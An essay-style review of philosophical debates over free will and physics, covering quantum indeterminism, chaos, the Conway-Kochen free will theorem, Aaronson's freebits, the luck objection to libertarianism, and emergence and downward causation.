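Universal determinism requires the universe to have a perfectly definite state. Potter and colleagues argue that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules this out, because the more sharply defined a particle's position is, the less sharply defined its momentum is. They hold that this is a fact about the world, not just a limit on measurement. As evidence they cite zero-point energy, the energy that remains in a system even at absolute zero. If the particles stopped completely, they reason, both position and momentum would be exact, which the principle forbids.

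This assumes without argument that Bohm's theory is false. In that theory, particles have exact positions and velocities at every moment, and the uncertainty principle limits what measurements can reveal about them. Potter and colleagues write only that zero-point energy is "consistent with" their reading, which is true, but Bohm's theory predicts it too, so it does not favour either one. In the lowest energy state of a simple oscillator, a de Broglie–Bohm particle stands still, and the remaining energy comes from the wave function's effect on it.

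They also argue against him that Bell's theorem seems to rule out hidden variables, meaning facts about particles that the textbook wave function leaves out. But the theorem rules out only *local* hidden variables, and Bohm's are not local. Bell himself did much to popularise Bohm's theory. They object that many-worlds does not explain why only one possibility occurs in the universe we experience. Its defenders answer that every successor of the physicist experiences exactly one possibility.

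Potter and colleagues' case against classical determinism depends less on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. They first address what they call "Las Vegas arguments", which are meant to show that what happens in the quantum realm stays there. One appeals to decoherence, the process by which contact with the environment stops large objects from showing quantum interference. Decoherence explains why nobody sees a cat that is both alive and dead, but it does not remove the randomness, because it does not explain why the cat turns out to be alive rather than dead. Another appeals to averages, since the temperature of a gas stays steady even though its molecules move erratically. They accept this argument for a gas at equilibrium and for the orbits of planets over centuries, but reject it for chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow into large ones.

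### Chaos and the missing digits

Chaos alone does not make the future open. In a chaotic system like the weather, a small error in today's measurements will ruin a forecast for next month, but the weather could still follow exact laws from an exact starting point. Potter and colleagues accept this, and add the premise that there is no exact starting point. On their view, the temperature of the air has a definite value only to so many decimal places, and there is no fact about the digits after that.

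The "doubling map", a standard example in the mathematics of chaos, shows what this premise would do. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, and drop the whole part, which will be 0 or 1. Then repeat. In binary, doubling a number moves all its digits one place to the left, so every step removes the leading digit. Starting from 0.1011 in binary (0.6875 in ordinary decimals), the steps are:

| Step | Doubled number (binary) | Whole part dropped | What remains |
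|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.011 | 1 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1 | no digits left |

The whole parts that drop out are the original digits in order. If the starting number has infinitely many digits, they fix every later step, so the process is deterministic for ever. If it has only n digits, and there is no fact about the rest, they fix only n steps. After that, the number could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Doubling the precision fixes only one more step, so fixing a hundred steps would require a starting value exact to about one part in 10³⁰.

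Predicting real systems can be about as demanding. Potter and colleagues cite simulations of three black holes orbiting one another in which the outcome sometimes depended on differences in starting position smaller than the Planck length, often regarded as the shortest physically meaningful distance.

The answer therefore depends on whether the later digits exist. The physicists Flavio Del Santo and Nicolas Gisin give the main argument that they don't. A typical real number has infinitely many digits with no pattern, so it contains infinite information. Physics seems to limit how much information a finite region of space can hold, so no quantity in such a region can have a value exact to infinitely many digits.

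One weakness is that "information" may not mean the same thing in both premises. The physical limit is on entropy, and so on how many states of a region could in principle be told apart. It does not obviously limit the precision of a quantity that nothing could ever measure. Textbook quantum mechanics already contains such quantities. The state of a qubit, the simplest quantum system, depends on amplitudes that can vary continuously, but measuring it yields only a single 0 or 1. In de Broglie–Bohm theory, a particle's exact position is similarly hidden. Potter and colleagues also quote Karl Popper's remark that infinitely precise *knowledge* is unattainable, but a determinist can accept that.

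The argument also needs more than finite information, because a system with finitely many digits can be deterministic. A computer that runs the doubling map from 0.1011 fills the empty places with zeros and reaches zero after four steps every time. The future is open only if new digits appear that nothing earlier determined. That would be a new law, or at least a new interpretation of the old ones. It may be correct, but nobody has derived it from classical physics, and it is hard to imagine an experiment that could detect the missing digits.

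If the premise is granted, the result is what Potter and colleagues propose as "pervasive indefiniteness", in which every physical state is slightly fuzzy and the fuzziness of chaotic systems is always spreading into their future. This differs from the usual picture of a deterministic brain whose course is occasionally changed by a random quantum event. Potter and colleagues doubt that such events matter much, because they know of little evidence that one ion going left instead of right can generally change whether a neuron fires, or that one neuron's firing generally changes a decision. Mitchell compares the open future to a view that is out of focus and gets blurrier further ahead, whereas philosophers often picture it as a garden of forking paths.

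If brains are so well protected that a single neuron rarely matters, it is less clear that the hundredth digit of some quantity could affect them. One possible reply is that many tiny indefinite events can together do what one cannot. Potter and colleagues point out that a large molecule in a cell undergoes about 10¹⁴ collisions a second. Neuroscientists would have to determine whether the combined effect alters decisions or averages out, as it does in a gas.

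### The "free will" of particles

The Princeton mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen argued in *The Free Will Theorem* (2006), and in a stronger version in *The Strong Free Will Theorem* (2008), that if experimenters have free will, so do elementary particles. They call a response "free" if it is not a function of anything that happened earlier.

They consider a pair of particles on which two distant experimenters, A and B, make measurements. Each measurement along a direction in space gives 0 or 1. A measures her particle along three directions at right angles, which she picks from a list of 40 such sets. B measures his along one direction, which he picks from a list of 33. The proof uses three axioms:

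- **SPIN:** measurements along three directions at right angles always give two 1s and one 0.
- **TWIN:** if B's direction is one of A's three, his result matches hers for that direction.
- **MIN:** each experimenter can choose any direction or set on the list, and the choice makes no difference to the other particle's result.

Quantum mechanics predicts SPIN and TWIN. Relativity motivates MIN, because the measurements are too far apart for light to travel between them in time, and observers moving at different speeds disagree about which came first. The proof then runs as follows:

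1. Suppose that the past fixes how each particle will respond to any measurement.
2. By MIN, the response of B's particle does not depend on what A chooses. So the past fixes a list with a 0 or 1 for each of B's 33 directions.
3. By TWIN, the responses of A's particle have to agree with that list.
4. By SPIN, the list must therefore give two 1s and one 0 for any three of its directions at right angles.
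5. No such list is possible. Kochen and Ernst Specker proved a result of this kind in 1967, and the 33 directions are a later, simpler example.
6. So the past does not fix the responses.

The experimenters' freedom matters at step 2. If the past forced B to measure one particular direction, it would need to fix only one entry, and there would be no contradiction.

Cator and Landsman (2014) observe in *Constraints on determinism* that it is odd to assume that the past determines the particles but not the people measuring them. This assumption also makes the proof look almost circular. They repair the proof by letting the state of the world determine the experimenters' choices too, and assuming only that every combination of choices and hidden particle states is possible. This removes the apparent circularity, but it also removes free will from the theorem, since two machines could make choices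 that are independent in this way. The new result is very like Bell's in that it shows determinism conflicts with locality, independent choices and some predictions of quantum mechanics. It has the advantage of needing no probabilities, but when Cator and Landsman wrote, nobody had done the experiment with particles of the required kind.

Aaronson suggests renaming the free will theorem the "freshly-generated randomness theorem". Conway and Kochen disagree, arguing that randomness alone could not explain the particles' behaviour, because a random process could just as well draw all its numbers in advance. The numbers would then be part of the past, and the theorem would apply to them.

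Goldstein, Tausk and colleagues (2009), in *What Does the Free Will Theorem Actually Prove?*, found the mistake in this reply. Conway and Kochen imagine a random sequence prepared in advance for each of the 40 × 33 = 1,320 combinations of choices. But which sequence applies to A's particle would then depend on B's choice, which violates MIN. Randomness that arises during the measurement avoids this problem. The ordinary quantum probabilities satisfy all three axioms, since B's choice doesn't affect the probabilities for A's particle considered alone.

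Conway and Kochen's free will theorem is compatible with the particles' responses being pure chance. In their sense of the word, a radioactive atom decays freely, although it has no reasons or desires and cannot consider alternatives. They find it natural to suppose that the freedom of particles ultimately explains ours, but they admit that nobody understands the connection. Someone who concludes that a response was freely chosen because it is not a function of the past is using "free" in two senses.

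### Aaronson's freebits

Aaronson agrees that quantum chance is not freedom. He imagines a robot that uses radioactive decay as a source of random numbers. If someone replaced the radioactive material with a computer program that produced similar-looking numbers, it would be strange to say that the robot had lost its free will. He is interested in a stronger kind of unpredictability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty after Frank Knight. Almost everyone would put the chance that the last digit of the Dow Jones average will be even in three weeks at one half, but there is no agreed way to arrive at a probability that humans will make contact with extraterrestrials in the next 500 years.

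A "freebit" is a qubit whose uncertainty can't be expressed as probabilities, even by someone who has the most complete physical description possible. Aaronson thinks freebits could come only from the initial state of the universe, because no known law gives probabilities for it. They have to be quantum because, by the no-cloning theorem, nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. A sufficiently advanced scanner could read an ordinary bit in someone's brain without disturbing it, but measuring an unknown qubit generally changes it and reveals very little.

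A freebit might affect a decision like this. A photon that has travelled undisturbed since the early universe strikes an electron in a woman's brain. This slightly shifts some molecules near a sodium channel, one of the tiny gates that control whether a neuron fires. The channel opens, the neuron fires, others follow, and she orders tea.

For this to work, the photon's state must not be traceable to anything large that a predictor could have measured earlier. Laser light would not work, because the predictor could examine the laser. The photon must also affect her behaviour within a reasonable time, seconds rather than a year, and without leaving other large traces that reveal its state. Aaronson considers the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe, as a possible carrier. But it dates from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, so the freebits would first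 have had to survive the hot early universe. It would also be strange if people lost their freedom in a deep mine because the radiation could not reach them.

He claims only that the picture is coherent and that evidence could refute it, not that it is true. Evidence against it could include a demonstration that brains are as predictable as computers with random-number generators attached. He also does not claim to have explained free will. He sets aside the "will" part, what makes a choice a person's own, as outside science, and admits to a "bait-and-switch" in replacing the old question with one about prediction. He regards unpredictability as necessary but not sufficient for free will, and acknowledges that many people would call their choices free even if a computer had predicted them all.

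Freebits also do not make the future open in the sense that matters for determinism. Aaronson accepts that the complete microscopic past fixes the future, apart from ordinary quantum chance. He replies to the consequence argument by denying that this past is entirely beyond our control. On his view, we can say without contradicting physics that a choice today helps to settle which of many microscopic pasts was real, as long as those pasts agree on everything that anyone could have observed without disturbing it. This is a version of the compatibilist reply that denies the fixity of the past. The no-cloning theorem helps him avoid contradictions, but it gives no reason to think that the choice influences the past.

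The objection Aaronson takes most seriously imagines an artificial intelligence that runs on a deterministic computer and, when it cannot decide between two options, breaks the tie using the movements of a gerbil in a box. If freebits make the gerbil unpredictable in the Knightian sense, then the whole system is unpredictable in that sense too. But it seems absurd that the machine should gain a capacity for freedom from the gerbil and lose it when somebody disconnects the box.

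Aaronson replies that the gerbil is easy to detach, whereas the unpredictable parts of a brain may be so involved in its thinking that nobody could replace them without changing the person. That might explain why nobody could copy her, but not what the unpredictable parts contribute to her decision. Even if nobody could remove the gerbil, the reasons for its movements would still have nothing to do with whether she should order coffee or tea.

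## Chance and control in undetermined choices

Suppose the laws of physics and the exact state of a woman's brain allow her to order either coffee or tea, and she orders coffee. The consequence argument doesn't apply to her, because the distant past did not determine what she would order. But it isn't clear that she determined it either. If everything about her was compatible with either order up to the moment of choice, her ordering coffee seems to be a matter of luck. This is the luck objection, the main objection to libertarianism about free will. Its versions differ over where chance enters a decision and why it would take away control.

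### Replaying a choice

Van Inwagen devised one of the best-known versions, although he is a libertarian himself. Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, retells it with a woman called Jane, who is choosing between a holiday in Hawaii, where she could swim and read, and one in Colorado, where she could hike. She has good reasons for both, thinks for a long time, and chooses Hawaii. God then returns the universe to exactly the state it was in one minute before her decision and lets it run forward again. He does this thousands of times. The argument runs roughly as follows:

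1. If Jane's decision was undetermined, she chooses Hawaii in some replays and Colorado in others.
2. As the replays mount up, the share of Hawaii choices settles towards some figure, say 57%. This is the objective probability that she would choose Hawaii.
3. So it is a matter of chance which way any one replay goes.
4. If it is a matter of chance which option Jane chooses, she does not control which one she chooses.
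5. The original decision was no different from the replays, so she did not control that either.

The word "chance" may change its meaning between steps 3 and 4. In step 3 it means that nothing earlier determined the result, but step 4 needs it to mean that Jane had no control over the result, as in a lottery. Libertarians deny that the first implies the second. Laura Ekstrom objected in 2003 that the argument fails if such words keep a single meaning. Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, replies that van Inwagen needs a weaker premise than the one she attributes to him. A defender could also make the argument without the word "chance". Jane has the same character and reasons at the start of every replay, so nothing about her at that point explains why she goes to Hawaii in one and Colorado in another. Van Inwagen despairs of solving this problem, but he still believes in free will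 and concludes that it is a mystery.

Moore, in *Libertarian Free Will and the Physical Indeterminism Luck Objection*, gives a version in which chancy physical processes, such as the opening of a calcium channel at the end of a neuron, cause our decisions. Nobody controls those processes, and nobody controls the effects of a cause they don't control, so nobody controls their decisions. To support the claim that nobody controls the processes, Moore starts with an atom that decayed in remote space billions of years ago. Nobody controlled that decay, and particles behave the same way everywhere, so nobody controls an electron on Earth today or the calcium channel either.

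The premise about effects is doubtful. A typist controls which words she types, although she couldn't move any single muscle fibre on its own. The argument would also work just as well if brain processes were deterministic, so a compatibilist can't use it against libertarians without giving up compatibilism.

### Hobart on character and chance

The classic argument that chance can only reduce freedom comes from R. E. Hobart, the pen name of the American philosopher Dickinson Miller. In "Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It" (1934), he argues that an act is mine because it comes from my character and wishes. To the extent that nothing about me determines the act, it does not come from me, and a decision with no cause would be no more mine than one a demon had put into my head.

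Cyr argues in *Taking Hobart Seriously* that, for Hobart, a free act requires only that its immediate causes determine it. On this reading, an atom that decays at random in another galaxy makes no difference to anyone's freedom. Hobart allowed that there might be "slight undetermined swervings" in the world, and said only that they are "no gain to freedom, but sheer loss of it". Many philosophers have nevertheless taken him to mean that nobody is free unless the whole world is deterministic, and some have misquoted his title with "determinism" in place of "determination".

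Cyr thinks even this is too strong. If a man's honesty makes it 99.9% likely that he will return a lost wallet, and he returns it, the remaining 0.1% chance that he wouldn't hardly seems to make him unfree. Hobart also assumed that an undetermined act has no cause. Elizabeth Anscombe argued in 1971 that a cause can produce its effect without guaranteeing it, and philosophers of free will now generally accept this. But that 0.1% doesn't make the man with the wallet any freer either. Libertarians therefore have to explain both how an undetermined choice can be under the agent's control and why being undetermined would make it freer. Cyr regards these as a single problem.

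Compatibilists have a related problem. Most do not claim that determinism is true, so they have to allow that people could be free in an indeterministic world. Mackie (2018), in *Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Chance*, points out that some indeterminism is plainly harmless. If Alan decides to buy a book, but there was a real chance that he would drop dead before deciding, his decision is still free. The case is harder if the chance was that he would do something else rather than decide to buy the book. If compatibilists say that this chance would ruin his control, they make human freedom depend on what physicists discover. If they say it wouldn't, they can't simply use the luck objection against libertarians. Mackie thinks they can escape this difficulty, but not easily.

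### Torn decisions

Robert Kane, the most influential recent libertarian, concentrates on decisions that a person's character does not settle. In his main example, a businesswoman is hurrying to a meeting important to her career when she sees someone being attacked in an alley. She thinks she ought to stop and help, but she is ambitious and also wants to go on. Kane holds that she is making two efforts at once, one to choose to help and one to choose to go on. The efforts obstruct each other, and this conflict causes chancy activity in her brain, so which effort will succeed is undetermined. Whichever does, she succeeds in something she was trying to do, for her own reasons.

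Kane supports this with the example of a man who, while arguing with his wife, swings his arm down to break her glass table. Suppose that some randomness in his nerves makes it undetermined whether he will hit it hard enough. If the table breaks, he can't excuse himself by saying that chance broke it.

Kane calls decisions like the businesswoman's "self-forming actions", because they help to make people who they are. Not every free act has to be one. A woman who has often chosen to help may develop a character that leaves her no alternative, and Kane would still hold her responsible for helping. He can therefore accept much of what Hobart says about character, provided that undetermined choices helped to form it.

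The table example shows that someone can be responsible for an undetermined result. But the husband wanted only one result, and chance could only have made him fail. The businesswoman is trying to do two incompatible things, and chance determines which attempt succeeds. Kane has a good case that she acts on purpose and for a reason either way. But the luck objection is about whether she controls *which* of the two she does, and that doesn't follow. It is also odd to say that she is trying to make both choices, when most people in her position would say they were trying to make up their minds.

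Balaguer (2019), in *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism*, does without the double effort. He defines a torn decision as one in which a person has reasons for several options, has no belief about which is best, and decides while still feeling torn. His example is someone who gets an offer from the institution of her dreams, in a city she hates, and still can't decide when the deadline arrives. Choosing between cereal and yogurt can also be a torn decision. Balaguer considers it a scientific question whether any of these decisions is undetermined. The relevant kind of indeterminism requires that the probabilities at the moment of choice match how the choice feels, so that two options that seem equally good each have a probability of about one half, and that nothing else significantly affects which option the person chooses.

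Balaguer assumes that decisions are physical events in the brain. If a torn decision between chocolate and vanilla ice cream is undetermined, then some undetermined event makes the outcome chocolate rather than vanilla. He argues that this event is the person's conscious decision itself, and that no earlier random event causes it.

This is a good answer to the worry that stray particles control a person's choices, but it doesn't show that the person controls them. A radioactive atom's decay is also undetermined, and nobody thinks the atom controls it. Balaguer also claims that when the undetermined event is a person's conscious decision, she is its author, and that this is all the control a libertarian should want. Critics reply that the decision is hers whichever way it goes, so the fact that it is hers can't explain why it went one way rather than the other. Moore concludes that neither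 Balaguer nor Kane fully answers this objection, although he finds one reading of Kane promising.

### Chance before the choice

Two-stage models put the chance earlier. In the first stage, ideas about what to do occur to a person partly at random. In the second, she evaluates them and chooses the one she judges best. William James suggested something like this in 1884, and Dennett and Alfred Mele later worked out versions, although neither claimed that free will requires it. The woman at the café might happen to think of hot chocolate, remember that she hasn't had any for months, and order it. If hot chocolate hadn't occurred to her, she would have ordered coffee. Her order was undetermined before she started thinking, but once she had considered the options her preferences determined it, as Hobart wanted.

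Some biological evidence supports the first stage. Potter describes how noradrenaline released in the brain can disrupt patterns of activity that correspond to previously favoured actions, which lets a wider range of ideas come up when the old ones aren't working. In this way, an animal can use noise to search for something better to do.

The two-stage model places the indeterminism where the woman has least control. She does not choose whether hot chocolate comes to mind, and given what does come to mind, she could not have ordered anything else. A deterministic process that produced equally varied ideas would seem to serve her just as well, just as a program could replace the radioactive source in Aaronson's robot. An incompatibilist may still prefer the undetermined version because in it the distant past does not fix her order. That is a reason to deny that the past controls her, but it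 does not yet show that she has more control.

### The agent as a cause

Kane and Balaguer hold that events, such as someone's wanting to help, cause decisions. Derk Pereboom objects that the agent then disappears. If a woman's moral reasons favour one option and her self-interest favours the other equally strongly, the events leave open which she will choose. Since on their view nothing but events causes her decision, nothing about her settles which option she takes.

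Agent-causal libertarians, such as Roderick Chisholm and Timothy O'Connor, reply that the woman herself is a cause of her decision. On their view, a person can bring about a decision without this consisting in one event causing another. Helen Steward holds that agency is incompatible with determinism and also with a standard form of indeterminism. Beebee (2014), in *Radical indeterminism and top-down causation*, thinks this needs a stronger argument than Steward gives.

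Agent causation fills the gap that Pereboom points to, but van Inwagen's replay argument still applies. In some replays Jane causes a decision to go to Hawaii and in others a decision to go to Colorado, with the same reasons and the same power to cause either. If the difference is mysterious when events cause the decision, it is hard to see why it would be less mysterious when Jane causes it. Agent-causal theorists can answer that causing one decision or the other is the same thing as controlling which one happens, and that asking for a further explanation amounts to asking for determinism. Neither side has found a way to settle this without assuming its own view of control.

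### A million duplicates

The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell argues that indeterministic physics leaves "causal slack", meaning that physics allows several futures and the organism as a whole settles which one happens. Goff replies in *Does Quantum Mechanics allow for Free Will?* that the slack is much smaller than it looks, because quantum mechanics still fixes the probabilities.

Goff imagines that he is about to decide whether to water his plant. Suppose the Born rule gives a 90% chance that his particles will end up arranged as they would be if he watered it. If someone made a million exact physical duplicates of him, about 900,000 would water their plants, and the number would be about the same for a second million. Goff argues that if the decision were wholly up to each duplicate, we should not be able to predict this number.

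The word "about" leaves very little room for free will, although a reader of the post objected that it leaves all the flexibility free will needs. If the duplicates decide independently, the standard deviation of the total is √(1,000,000 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 300, so in roughly 997 runs out of 1,000 the total will lie between 899,100 and 900,900. If the duplicates' own contribution raised the rate from 90% to 90.1%, the expected total would rise by 1,000, more than three standard deviations. An experimenter who could run this experiment would soon notice that the predictions of quantum mechanics were wrong for people.

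Goff goes further and says that objective probabilities constrain choices as much as deterministic laws do. That is true of the total across the duplicates, but not of a single duplicate. Any one of them can leave the plant dry without contradicting the prediction, whereas a deterministic law would allow him only one choice.

His premise that free choices would show no fixed frequency is also open to doubt. If a million copies of a kind woman came across a drowning child, nearly all would pull the child out, and nobody would infer that they weren't free. People with the same reasons tend to do the same things. But that doesn't explain why the strength of their reasons should match, to within a tenth of a percentage point, a probability that a physicist could have calculated from their particles.

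Pereboom had raised a similar problem in *Living Without Free Will* (2001), as an objection to agent causation. He considers all the possible actions whose physical component has a probability of about 0.32. Over a large number of cases, physics leads us to expect about 32% of them to happen. If agents, acting as causes in their own right, settle which ones happen, it would be a wild coincidence for the proportion to come out so close to 32%. Goff compares copies of one person making one choice, while Pereboom compares different choices. Pereboom also makes the weaker claim that it would be incredible if free choices never departed from the predicted frequency, not that they would be bound to depart from it.

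An agent-causal theorist can avoid the coincidence by holding that an agent's power to choose comes with probabilities set by her reasons. But this gives van Inwagen the objective probabilities that step 2 of his argument requires. Balaguer, by contrast, identifies the decision with a physical event and accepts that it has a physical probability. He can therefore accept that a million people facing his torn decision between two options would split about 500,000 each way, with a standard deviation of 500. Goff's argument works against those who think the agent adds something to what physics already makes probable.

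### Constraining an openness already there

Potter and Mitchell reply to the luck objection at length in "Chance, Choice, and Control", a chapter they wrote together for Potter's thesis. They distinguish five versions:

| Luck objection | Reason for doubting the agent's control | Potter and Mitchell's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Reductive | Random events in her brain cause her choice | No single random event does; the whole organism constrains many noisy ones |
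| Objective probabilities | Her choice is a draw from odds fixed in advance | Nothing fixes the odds before she deliberates |
| Disappearing agent | Nothing about her settles which motive wins | She settles it by giving weights to her reasons |
| Contrastive | Her reasons don't explain why she chose one option *rather than* the other | The weights she gave them explain it |
| Present luck | She might choose against her own judgement at the last instant | She couldn't, and she has no need to |

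Potter and Mitchell's replies rely on pervasive indefiniteness, the fuzziness that they think keeps the brain's future open. They argue that the organism's task is to narrow that future down. They compare this to the way a computer's hardware and software constrain where its electrons go without breaking any law of physics. Living things have to constrain their parts in this way to stay alive, and natural selection has favoured those that do it well, so the control can't be mere randomness. An organism doesn't have to control every molecule, but needs only enough control to get what it wants at the level of detail it cares about.

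They offer two arguments against objective probabilities. The first, from Lara Buchak, is that van Inwagen assumes what he needs to prove. Any number of replays will produce some ratio of Hawaii to Colorado choices, but this does not show that there was a true probability for the ratio to converge on. The second is that Jane's brain could not contain, before she deliberates, a weighted list of every option she might consider in every situation she might meet, because there are far too many. She has to work out the options and their weights as she goes, and a replay could go differently at any stage.

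The second argument seems to rest on a confusion between storing a probability and having one. The atmosphere contains no list of next month's storms, but its present state and the laws of physics may still make a storm in Dublin on the 14th 20% likely. The same could be true of Jane's brain, however much work she has yet to do. Buchak's point is fair against van Inwagen, who gives no independent reason to believe in the probabilities, but it is less effective against Goff, who gets them from the Born rule. To answer Goff, Potter and Mitchell would have to hold that physics leaves even the probabilities of a person's actions unsettled, which goes beyond the indeterminism of textbook quantum mechanics. Goff would rather say that the laws of physics hold only if nothing else interferes.

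Potter and Mitchell's reply to the contrastive objection is also incomplete. Neil Levy, the objection's main proponent, says that Jane's reasons explain why she chose between Hawaii and Colorado and not, say, Afghanistan, but not why she chose Hawaii over Colorado. Potter and Mitchell answer that by the end of her deliberation she had given more weight to her reasons for Hawaii. McCall and Lowe had replied to Levy similarly, arguing that reasons can explain a choice without necessitating it and that deliberation is a continuous process, not a string of chance events. But this leaves open why Jane weighted her reasons that way, when in another replay she would have done the opposite. Potter and Mitchell grant that nothing about her *before* she deliberated explains it, but insist that she controls the process, if noisily. Spreading the chance over an hour of thought makes the decision look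 more like something she did, but it does not identify anything in her that made the difference.

Many libertarians think Jane chose Hawaii freely only if she could have chosen Colorado right up to the instant of her choice, with all her thoughts unchanged. Potter and Mitchell concede to critics who raise the problem of present luck that this would be a power to act irrationally, and they deny that Jane has it. In their view, she could have done otherwise in the sense that both options were open when she began to deliberate and she could have kept thinking and changed her mind.

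Potter and Mitchell think chance plays a larger part in decisions that don't matter. In Benjamin Libet's experiments of the early 1980s, people moved a hand whenever they felt the urge, and electrical activity in the brain began to build up several hundred milliseconds before they reported feeling that urge. Many scientists concluded that the brain decides before the person does. Potter and Mitchell think it more likely that the participants' brains let random noise build up until it crossed a threshold, since the participants had no reason to prefer one moment to another. They cite a 2019 study by Uri Maoz and colleagues, who did not find the build-up of electrical activity when people made choices they cared about.

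### Whether openness adds responsibility

In October 2025 Tom Clark, who writes on naturalism and free will, published *The Disutility of Indeterminism*, a commentary on the chapter. He accepts that evolved organisms have robust causal powers, but denies that indeterminism makes the use of those powers any more up to them. He asks why anyone would want the power to act otherwise than her character, desires and deliberation determine, since it would separate her from her own choice. This argument echoes Hobart's, and it has less force against Potter and Mitchell than against other libertarians, because Potter and Mitchell have already given up the power to choose against one's own judgement.

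Clark's other criticism is more serious. On Potter and Mitchell's account, agents gain control by constraining chance, and this constraint makes their actions their own. An agent who deliberated in the same way in a deterministic world would therefore seem just as responsible. Potter and Mitchell could reply that in a deterministic world the particles would determine everything that happens, leaving the organism with nothing to do. But in their own example of a computer, the layout of a chip constrains its electrons whether or not the laws governing them are deterministic. If that kind of constraint is enough for control, determinism allows control. If it isn't, they need a causal power in the whole organism that goes beyond the physics of its parts.

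Clark also assumes that controlling a choice means necessitating it. Potter and Mitchell deny this, and they seem to be right, because a sailor in gusty wind controls where her boat goes even though she can't guarantee its exact path. But she would control it better in a steady wind, so the example supports Clark's view that chance adds nothing.

A libertarian can concede that and say that indeterminism only removes an obstacle to freedom. Unlocking a prisoner's door does not make her any better at walking, but she can't leave while it is locked. Similarly, indeterminism might give Jane no extra control and still be necessary for her to be free, because otherwise the past and the laws of nature would settle what she does. This position is coherent, but it makes the case for libertarianism depend on the premises of the consequence argument, which compatibilists reject. It also does not solve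 the problem of luck. If Jane were choosing between telling the truth and lying, she would lie in some replays and not in others. Libertarians would have to say that she deserves blame only in the replays where she lies, although she began all of them as the same person with the same reasons.

Physicists could in principle find out whether the Born rule fixes precise odds for human decisions, but no experiment could show whether Jane needs to have settled the difference between the replays to deserve blame. Carstensen argues that the question about blame is a choice about the concept of free will. We can either stop applying the concept to agents whose decisions are undetermined or accept that some randomness is part of it.

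## Emergence and causation from the mental to the physical

Potter and Mitchell hold that an organism controls its choices by constraining its own molecules. But if physics settles what the molecules do, or how likely they are to do it, the organism seems to have nothing left to add. A common answer is that organisms and minds are emergent, and that emergent things can act on the parts that make them up, which philosophers call downward causation. Whether this answer helps depends on what "emergent" means. Nearly everyone accepts weak emergence, but strong emergence would require particles in brains to behave differently than known physics predicts.

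### Temperature, traffic jams and minds

Emergence is weak if a higher-level pattern follows from the lower-level facts and laws, even if it is surprising or hard to compute. It is strong if a new property or causal power does not follow from them. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the subject across the sciences, cites the philosopher David Chalmers's definition of strong emergence, under which nobody could deduce the higher-level facts from the lower-level ones, even in principle.

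Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, offer a test for weak emergence that does not depend on whether anyone is surprised. A physicist who knows the exact state of a system's parts could calculate their state a minute from now and then summarise it. She could also summarise their present state and apply the higher-level laws to that summary. If both methods give at least approximately the same answer, the higher-level theory is weakly emergent.

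*The Architecture of Inter-Level Representation* (2026) treats temperature as the model case of a successful reduction. No single molecule has a temperature, but anyone who knew the speeds of all the molecules in a gas could work out its temperature with a short formula.

When one driver on a busy motorway brakes, the driver behind brakes a little harder, and soon a traffic jam forms. The jam moves backwards along the road, although every driver in it wants to go forwards, and it can last longer than any car stays in it. Nobody could predict the jam from a description of one car, but a simulation with enough drivers will produce jams from nothing more than a rule for keeping their distance. This fits Mark Bedau's account of weak emergence, on which, as Carroll and Parola explain, someone could simulate the lower-level theory on a computer and read off the higher-level behaviour. The jam also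 causes people to be late, but it delays each driver only through the car in front of her.

The mind is the disputed case, partly because it raises two questions. One is whether someone who knew everything about a woman's neurons could deduce what coffee tastes like to her. The other is whether her neurons behave as the physics of their parts predicts. Someone could answer no to the first and yes to the second. Experience would then be strongly emergent, but it would not make any ion move differently from what physics predicts. Emergence could free her choices from physics only if the answer to the second question is no. If the answer is yes, her decision to order coffee is weakly emergent, like the jam, even if no computer could ever run the simulation.

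*Emergence* reports its author's impression that most physicists accept only weak emergence, and names George Ellis and Barbara Drossel as exceptions. According to *What is emergence, after all?* (2025), scientists who use the word "emergence" almost always mean the weak kind.

Yudkowsky complains in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007) that the word "emergence" often explains nothing. Someone who hears that intelligence emerges from neurons learns only that it comes from neurons, and can't predict anything new about either. He suggests replacing "emergent" with "magical" in such sentences to see whether they lose anything. The complaint is fair when the word stands in for an explanation. In the traffic simulation, the rule for keeping a distance explains the jams, and "emergent" only labels the result. *The Architecture of Inter-Level Representation* makes the related criticism that calling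 something weakly emergent doesn't tell researchers whether any particular way of deriving it could succeed.

### Murphy and Ellis on downward causation

Nancey Murphy and the cosmologist George Ellis, who later co-wrote Potter and Mitchell's paper against determinism, used emergence to defend human freedom in a 1996 book. *Physicalism Without Reductionism* (Murphy 1999) sets out the philosophical part of the case. Murphy accepts that nothing non-physical needs to be added to matter to make a person, but she rejects what she calls causal reductionism, the view that the behaviour of the parts determines the behaviour of the whole.

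Murphy starts by revising the definition of supervenience, which usually says that there can be no higher-level difference without a lower-level one. She says instead that a thing has a higher-level property because it has a lower-level one *under certain circumstances*. Suppose she and a friend agree that a lit lamp in her window means "I'm home" on Mondays and "I'm out" on other days. The same electrical state then has opposite meanings on Monday and Tuesday, and days of the week can't be defined in electrical terms. Similarly, it was good of St Francis to give away all his money, but it might not have been if he had had a family to support. Murphy concludes that such higher-level facts do not reduce to lower-level ones, and that explaining what causes human actions usually requires mentioning reasons and judgements.

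The lamp example shows that the message does not supervene on the lamp alone. The message could still supervene on the wider physical world, because the calendar, the clocks and the two friends' memories of their agreement are physical too, at least for a physicalist. If someone duplicated all of these along with the lamp, the message would be the same.

In *Nonreductive Physicalism and Free Will*, a lecture for the Metanexus Institute, Murphy explains how a whole might act on its parts. She draws on the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, who holds that a larger pattern selects which of its parts' causal powers are active, without altering the laws of physics. For example, a sodium ion drifts in sea water, but in a neuron it can take part in a nerve impulse because of the membrane and channels around it. Murphy also cites natural selection, which has given worker termites very efficient jaws,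 as an example of a larger system selecting among smaller things.

Murphy raises an objection herself. To affect a part, the whole must make it do something it would not otherwise have done. If the whole does this by ordinary physical means, the ordinary laws cover it and causation still runs from the bottom up. If it uses other means, its influence seems spooky. She replies with Alicia Juarrero's idea that wholes constrain their parts without pushing them. For example, if three card players hold all four aces, the fourth player can't have one, although nobody has exerted a force on her cards.

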